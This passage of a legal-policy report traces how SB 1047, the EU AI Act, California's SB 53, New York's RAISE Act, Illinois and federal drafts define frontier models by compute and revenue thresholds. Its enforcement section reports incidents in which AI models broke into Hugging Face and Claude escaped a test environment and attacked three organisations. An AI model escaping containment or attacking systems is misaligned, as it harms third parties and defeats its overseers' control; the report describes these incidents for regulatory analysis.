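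The committee also abolished the limited duty exemption, leaving the final bill with a narrower definition and no exemption for models that met it. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, and the committee saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill based on the assumption that all of them were risky.

### Who asked for the change

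Wiener had signalled the change in a letter of 20 May, which the campaign site SafeSecureAI (2024) published. He wrote that he had met people from the open source community, start-ups and universities, and was considering amending the definition of a covered model. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the "similar or greater performance" clause would gradually catch smaller developers.

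Transformer's *Wiener* describes a public meeting where Wiener announced the $100 million condition and said, "We're not looking to cover startups". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors, said the definition was aimed at a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Some of the bill's supporters thought the concession was too large. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the move from "or" to "and" "severely weakens" the bill. He was right about the definition, because the old clause was the only part of the bill that would have kept up with better training methods automatically.

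The amendment did not win over the opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless", because young AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence it pointed to start-ups that had raised over $100 million from investors, but that is different from spending that much on compute for one model. The firm also predicted that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would soon bring many start-ups within the thresholds. This was a fair objection to a fixed compute figure, but cheaper chips also reduce the cost of a given training run, so under the combined test they would also have taken models out of the law.

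The letter's criticism of the fine-tuning clause was stronger, because the clause then had a compute threshold but no cost floor. The final text added the $10 million floor. The firm still overstated its case by counting three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. Those models had used that much compute in their original training, but the clause applied to companies that used that much to modify somebody else's covered model. The firm also compared the bill with the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s, whose limits, it said, would apply to today's smartphones.

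Developers of open models had a separate complaint. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, since they have little control over a model once others have downloaded it. A definition based on compute or cost could not resolve this complaint, because a model's size is unrelated to how its developer releases it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill to the end, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

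### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the definition was central to his explanation. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and compute or by the risks they pose. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

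Newsom's first argument is the objection about proxies, and the summer's amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to it. The May text would have covered some smaller models with strong general performance, but not specialised ones. Biden's order had covered one kind of specialised model by setting a lower compute threshold for biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. If Newsom's concern was small, dangerous models, the legislature could have added a similar clause without abandoning compute.

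Newsom's second argument suggests a different kind of law, one that regulates uses. *Legal Considerations* finds that the setting in which people use a system rarely reveals enough about a model's risk to define a class of models by itself. Kagan had already answered the case for regulating uses at the public meeting, where he said that the worst uses are illegal anyway and that a law against them will not stop a terrorist group with a powerful enough model.

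In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that the governor had faced heavy lobbying, and he did not believe Newsom's stated reason, that the bill covered too little. Newsom had spoken publicly about the danger of overregulating AI before the bill reached him, which fits that suspicion but does not prove it. In his veto message, Newsom also left open the possibility of a narrower law. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if it rested on evidence. He then convened a panel of experts, whose report shaped the law that Wiener carried the following year.

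## How the EU defined systemic risk (2023–2026)

The EU's AI Act had been in force for almost two months when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Like the Californian bill, the Act uses training compute to pick out the most advanced models, but its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The legal test is whether a model is among the most advanced of its day. A model over the threshold is presumed to meet that test, but the company may try to show that it doesn't.

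According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament later added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### From "systemic risk" to a number

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

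Article 3(64) then defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act does not define "the most advanced models", but Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the provider proves otherwise.

The last definition in this chain does not mention harm. The test in Biden's order was whether a model could perform particular dangerous tasks, while the EU test is only how a model compares with others. Specific dangers are considered later, when a provider has to assess its model's risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental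 rights.

The comparison is also vague, because the Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close to them a model must come. On a strict reading, a model well ahead of all others would be the only one in the class, since no other model would match it. The European Commission takes a looser view in its July 2025 guidelines and asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced.

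The Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 set a fixed standard, so the class of models it covered would have kept growing. Under the EU definition, the class never empties because some model is always the most advanced, but older models can drop out. A model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later, and then it no longer poses a systemic risk in the Act's sense, even though its capabilities have not changed.

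Whether a moving threshold makes sense depends on the danger. If dozens of freely available models can write convincing propaganda, supervising the provider of one of them achieves little. But if a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it doesn't become safer because newer models can do it too. To cover the second case, lawmakers would have needed a fixed capability threshold as well as a moving one.

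The 10^25 threshold does not adjust automatically. As the most advanced models improve, a growing number of models exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. The Act handles these models one at a time, through a procedure in which the provider can argue that its model does not present systemic risks.

### What counts towards 10^25

The European Commission asks providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges existing weights into its model, it has to count the compute that produced them.

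When providers count a model's training compute, they can leave out testing, failed experiments that contributed only to their staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the model's answers during training. More importantly, if they distill a model from a larger one, they can leave out the larger model's training. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, 10^24 to generate private training text with it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a small model on that text. The small model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold however closely it matches the large model.

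The company might still have trouble treating the small model as separate, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model. It also lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The two passages are difficult to reconcile.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Compute accumulates over the model's whole life, so a model released below the threshold can cross it later if its provider keeps training it. Outsiders can check little of this, and the open letter that Uuk summarises lists compute use among the company claims the EU should learn to verify.

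### Notice, rebuttal and designation

A provider should estimate its compute before the main training run begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. If it expects to pass 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total compute.

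The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, data and training methods. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider's reply.

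Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most of the companies concerned meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. One criterion contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive, so the Commission could designate a modest model that works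 well as an agent.

| How a model enters the class | When the duties begin | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| It passes 10^25 FLOP and the provider notifies the Commission | When it passes the threshold | The Commission accepts arguments filed with the notice |
| The Commission designates it under Annex XIII | When the provider learns of the decision | The provider asks for a reassessment, at least six months later, with new reasons |
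| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | When it passed the threshold, so the duties are backdated; the provider also risks a fine | The guidelines set out no procedure |

A provider that wins its argument is free of the extra duties from the day it learns the result. But it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

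The notification system works less well for efficient models. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the field has high-impact capabilities, so Article 51 classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider has the duties that follow. But the Commission recognises a duty to notify only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when a model already in the class is modified substantially enough. The provider of the efficient model doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to find the model itself.

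### Why promised safeguards don't count

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The European Commission does not let providers base this argument on safeguards, existing or planned, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how customers use it.

The law requires companies in the class to have safeguards. If a company could leave the class by promising them, it would no longer have to test them, keep them working or report their failures. Safeguards can also stop working, because anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. A provider may still cite its safeguards as evidence that it is meeting its duties. Biden's order had also disregarded safeguards when defining which models it covered.

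It is hard to see which arguments of this second kind remain. The Commission gives no example of one that would succeed.

### A model just over the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its competitors have used twenty times as much compute to train their best models, and the company expects its model to score well below theirs on the standard benchmarks.

A company that knows before training that its model will exceed the compute threshold by 20% has to notify the Commission within two weeks and should attach its forecasts. The small excess helps its case against the presumption of systemic risk, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, but it isn't decisive, because the company may have found an unusually efficient way to train. If the finished model scores close to the leading models, the presumption will probably stand.

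The guidelines set no deadline for a decision, so a company that turns out to be right may spend months meeting obligations that should never have applied to it. That burden is small for a large laboratory but could be considerable for a firm with one model.

A company is in a weaker position if it notified the Commission in 2025, when its model was close to the top, and now claims that the model is no longer among the most advanced because others have overtaken it. The Commission compares a model with the field at the time of notification, and it provides for later reassessment only of models it designated under Annex XIII. The company could argue that the definition no longer covers its model, since "the most advanced models" are now different ones. That argument fits the Commission's account of a moving standard, but the guidelines offer no procedure for raising it.

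### A firm that modifies somebody else's model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Under a rule the European Commission set to fill this gap, the modifier normally becomes the provider of the new model if it uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original.

If a model in the systemic-risk class was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for becoming a provider by fine-tuning it is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold and takes on no provider duties. A firm that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. The law presumes that its version also has high-impact capabilities, and the firm must notify the Commission.

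The result can change if the original developer keeps its compute figure secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the Commission uses a third of the general threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm that used 5 × 10^24 is then over the limit and has all the duties, although neither model has changed. This gives developers that dislike competition from modified versions of their models a small reason to keep the figure secret.

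The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would favour people who modify small models. California's legislature replaced a relative limit with a fixed one in 2024. Both kinds of limit miss modifications that take little compute. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute, and describes its rule as mainly a preparation for the future. One reason it gives for the rule is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. Presumably the Commission expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes, including fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

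### The dispute over the threshold

Critics of the 10^25 threshold say it is too low and covers models that are no longer advanced. They also say, as American critics did, that compute itself has become a poor measure. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025), a legal news summary, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the familiar problems of efficiency and distillation. Raising the threshold would address the first complaint but make the second problem worse, because more of the efficient models would fall below it.

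France and Germany took up the first complaint and pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some safety researchers also wanted a revision. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, supported changing the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. A regulator with a limited staff can examine a few leading models more closely than a long list, so a researcher worried about catastrophe and a government worried about compliance costs can both want a shorter list.

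The training-compute threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed and might cover hundreds within a few years, according to a commentary in *AI Act Documents*. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so any count relies on estimates, such as those of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's count exceeded 30 in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), which took the figure from another outlet and rated its own evidence as weak. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

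The commentary in *AI Act Documents* suggests four remedies. The Commission could raise the compute threshold, let providers contest the presumption through a fast, reliable procedure, look for thresholds that measure capability, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The last would be the quickest because it needs no change to the law, but a later Commission could drop it just as quickly. A fast rebuttal procedure would keep the threshold and correct wrong classifications, but it would give the AI Office more work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

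A similar dispute arose over a threshold in US bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made banks with at least $50 billion in assets subject to stricter supervision. Regional banks complained that they were nothing like the largest Wall Street banks, whose failure could bring down the financial system, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep stricter rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the lighter rules it had adopted after the 2018 law had hampered its supervision of the bank.

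If the EU raised its threshold, the Commission would have similar discretion over the models that dropped below it. It could still designate them as posing systemic risk, but this power would protect the public only if the Commission used it.

Unlike the Federal Reserve, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. These are rules that the Commission adopts under a power in the law itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Act has no minimum cost like the one in SB 1047, so the Commission can usefully raise or lower the threshold.

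As far as anyone had reported, the Commission had not updated the compute threshold by early December 2026. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September, and it preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law, which became the AI Omnibus of 2026. An internal document from February 2026 set out its plans for the year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating a model. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update.

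The guidelines describe a standard that rises with the field, and the longer the threshold stays the same, the more the law's coverage depends on rebuttals that each company has to write and the Commission has to read. The case for waiting to raise it is that companies plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply, and that a higher threshold would immediately release some models from supervision.

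### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. From that date the Commission could also rule on rebuttals and designate models, but it could not impose fines for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for enforcement, which cover matters such as its access to models for evaluation (Sorainen, *European legal update*, 2026).

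The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office, so he had seen firsthand the Office's move away from a cooperative style of supervision.

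Borak (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is not a count of the companies with models in the systemic-risk class, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives it as the number asked about copyright, and every provider of a general-purpose model can face those questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the developers, and said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

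The first formal investigations may involve incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and for more in November, including how they had changed their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

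These cases also raise the question, separate from the 10^25 threshold, of whether the Act covers models during testing. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews reported doubts in October about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view, because they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and require providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from then on. The guidelines also treat serious cyberattacks connected with a model as incidents that the provider must report. But only the Court of Justice can settle how far the research exclusion extends, and the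 answer may also depend on whether the models under test were already on the market.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced that it had designated any model as posing systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep the list up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither its announcement of the start of enforcement nor its explanation of its new powers names any such model.

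## How "frontier model" entered US state law (2025–2026)

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by a fixed threshold, while the EU compares each model with the best models of its day. Under the three state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All three laws place most of their duties on these companies.

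California's definition of "frontier model" became law first, when Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. In the previous three months, legislators had changed both what the bill defined and who could redefine it.

### California's drafts

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a panel of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the panel considered any single threshold inadequate. It thought training compute, if lawmakers used it at all, might work best "as an initial filter to cheaply screen" for companies that deserve a closer look. It also wanted lawmakers to create a way to replace both the threshold number and the measure it is based on.

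Senator Scott Wiener built much of this advice into SB 53. The draft of 8 July 2025, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed for a hearing on 16 July, defined a "large developer" but did not define a frontier model. A large developer was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This draft and all the later texts define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A large developer's duties also covered its smaller foundation models. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but the published protocol had to explain how it decided that such models posed no material risk of catastrophe.

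| | Draft of 8 July | After the amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Smaller companies above 10^26 | Full duties | None | Light duties, such as a short report on each release |
| A large company's models below 10^26 | Included, unless the company explains why not | Included, unless the company explains why not | Left out |
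| Who can change the definition | The attorney general, within limits | The attorney general, within limits | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

Wiener accepted the $100 million revenue test at the committee's July hearing. The committee wanted to spare small start-ups, and Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. The committee cited the panel's report to support the test, presenting it as an answer to the panel's doubts about relying on compute alone, but the panel had cautioned against thresholds based on company size in the same report. The July amendments also deleted a proposed finding that 10^26 "captures only highly resourced developers", which the revenue test made unnecessary.

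By September Wiener had narrowed the bill again, to address what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "opposition concerns" in its second analysis. The committee did not say which changes answered which opponents. Raising the revenue threshold helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but it did not exempt them entirely. Under a new lower tier, any "frontier developer", whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each frontier model it releases, report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have had no duties under the July amendments but has these lighter ones under the enacted law.

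The other, less conspicuous September change to the scope limited the bill's main duties to "frontier models". This excluded a large company's smaller models, however capable they were.

### From regulation to recommendation

The attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" would have started in 2027. The July draft required the attorney general to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could check the result. The committee expected a new definition might use capabilities or money as well as compute.

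If the attorney general concluded that poorer companies, or companies well behind the leaders, posed a substantial risk of catastrophe, the attorney general had to report this to the legislature and could not add them to the definition. The power to update the definition could therefore have kept up with changes in technology among rich companies, but would not have covered a cheap and dangerous model from a small company.

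The enacted law requires the California Department of Technology to report recommended updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, after consulting academics, companies, the open source community and government bodies. It may suggest dropping compute from the definition. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, says this gives the department broader regulatory authority than New York's bill did, but that is an overstatement because the department can't issue a new definition. A bill would still have to pass both houses and be signed by the governor, and the companies that opposed SB 1047 could lobby against it at each stage.

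As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the department had published its first review.

### Which operations count

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer must count the compute used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that stops its main run at 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which is over the threshold. Without this rule, developers could have stayed under the threshold by moving work from the main run to later stages, which many were already doing to improve their models.

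The rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. If a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the original training and the fine-tuning together exceed the threshold, so the modified copy looks like a frontier model. But the small firm is probably not a frontier developer, because California's definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the firm itself used very little.

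The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked Wiener to state that the original developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The request is reasonable, since a developer cannot supervise strangers. But it would leave nobody responsible for a modified model if the modifier used too little compute to have duties of its own. The European Commission's one-third rule has a similar gap, though only for small modifications.

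### New York's first definition and its second

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Gluck sets out the definition as passed. A model was a frontier model if it met either of these descriptions:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the compute cost more than $100 million;
- its developer produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

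The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Accredited universities were exempt when doing academic research.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

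The amendments brought New York close to California's wording. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments deleted the $100 million cost floor and the clause on distillation, and replaced the spending test for developers with an annual revenue test of $500 million.

Removing the cost floor widened the class of frontier models, because falling chip prices can no longer take a model out of it, as they could have under SB 1047. However, removing the distillation clause excluded small models derived from large ones.

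The switch from spending to revenue also changed which companies have the main duties. A start-up with no sales that spends $400 million on training would have been a large developer under the act as passed, but is only a frontier developer under the amended act. A profitable company that trains one model just above the compute threshold for $50 million has the main duties only under the amended act. Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the amendment narrowed the group with additional obligations. That is probably right for now, because AI start-ups often spend far more than they earn.

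Hochul's complaint about specificity fits the distillation clause reasonably well, because developers train on other models' outputs in many ways and the definition did not say how much of this makes a model distilled. But the quoted part of her memorandum doesn't mention distillation, and the wish to match California is enough to explain the change. A company that does business in both states now has one test to apply.

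The amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department can presumably settle details, such as what makes a modification material, but it probably could not move the 10^26 threshold, which is in the statute.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois adopted almost the same definitions. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's act. Its main new requirement is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers.

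The Illinois legislature paid less attention to updating the definitions. An earlier bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review them. The engrossed text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, instead requires the state's emergency management agency to write a yearly report from 2029. The report is mostly about safety incidents, but it must also include "recommended updates to this Act, if any".

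In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million tier, but a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as even an ordinary frontier developer. In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The new bill measures developers by what they spend on AI as well as what they earn.

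| Text | Model test | Developer size for the main duties | Who may update the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | The legislature; the Department of Technology advises yearly |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in compute; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | The legislature |
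| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | The legislature; a state department can make detailed rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | The legislature; a state agency may advise yearly from 2029 |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Congress; a federal centre advises yearly from 2028 |
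| FRONTIER Act, bill | Over 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | A Commerce Department official, who may only raise the figures |

The FRONTIER Act also has a tier for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. In its 22 July text, the compute figure appears as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations, but the drafters must have meant 10^26.

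A more serious problem is that the official can only raise the thresholds. The bill requires the official to set each one at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If new methods made a model of 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would need to lower the threshold to meet these criteria but would have no power to do so. The House drafters gave officials real authority to shrink the class of covered models and developers, which no state legislature did, and left any expansion to Congress.

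Both federal texts would also displace state definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

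None of this has become law. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### A model distilled from a larger one

Distillation shows how much these small differences in wording matter. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue might train a large model, the "teacher", with 3 × 10^26 operations, then train a small model on the teacher's outputs with only 10^25. The teacher is a frontier model under every text in the table. The small model has some of the teacher's abilities, but its training used only a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

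California's July 2025 draft covered the small model because the company was a large developer, so the drafters did not need to mention distillation. To exclude the model, the company would have had to explain why it and models like it posed no material risk.

Under RAISE as passed, whether the two models were frontier models depended on the price of compute. At the 2024 price of about $1 per 10^18 operations, the teacher cost $300 million and the small model $10 million, so both exceeded their cost floors and qualified. Below 50 cents, the small model would have cost less than $5 million and would not have qualified. Below about 33 cents, the teacher would not have qualified either.

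The small model is not a frontier model on the ordinary reading of SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and both federal texts. The company still has duties concerning the teacher model, including assessing the risks of using it internally. But if it keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the small model, the release requires no transparency report. California encourages companies to report serious incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it.

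Officials and courts have to settle when a small model trained on a large one's outputs counts as a modification of it, because the compute count includes material modifications to a "preceding foundation model". If the company built the small model from scratch, it is hard to call it a modification of the large one. But companies can also make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and training what remains on the large one's outputs. That looks much more like a modification, and the count would then be 3.1 × 10^26. Two models with the same size and abilities could therefore fall on different sides of the compute threshold because their developers chose different starting weights.

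New York's Department of Financial Services might clarify this by rule. In California and Illinois, the agencies can recommend an amendment, but a dispute would otherwise go to court. The Great American draft would let the Commerce Department set criteria for a "substantial" modification, but it defines that term as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That definition has little bearing on training compute.

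The result changes again if a different company does the distilling, perhaps by buying access to the teacher and saving its answers. That company has used only 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier developer under the enacted laws, and California's July draft would not have covered it either. RAISE as passed would have counted the small model as a frontier model but imposed no duties on the company, because its $10 million in compute spending would have been far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer. New York's distillation clause would therefore have applied mainly to large companies that distil their own models, and would not have restrained cheap copies by smaller rivals.

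The EU threshold is more likely to include this model. Its own training is already at 10^25, and the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, so the total would exceed the threshold.

One argument for leaving distilled models out is that a company that has assessed the teacher already knows a good deal about the student, which is usually weaker. But the company may remove safeguards during distillation, intentionally or not, and a small model is cheaper to run and easier to spread. California's July approach addressed this without much burden, since a company could exclude harmless models if it explained why. Dropping that approach probably narrowed the law's coverage more than any other change between July and September.

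### How the 10^26 line ages

When President Biden's order introduced the threshold in October 2023, no known model exceeded it. By early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had. That summer, Wiener told the Assembly committee that the companies above the threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The line will soon describe something else. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed a projection from the International AI Safety Report that by 2026 some models would take about 100 times as much compute to train as models did in 2023, and by 2030 about 10,000 times as much. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations by common estimates. Multiplying it out gives

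- 2026: 100 × 2 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^27, or 20 times the line;
- 2030: 10,000 × 2 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^29, or 2,000 times the line.

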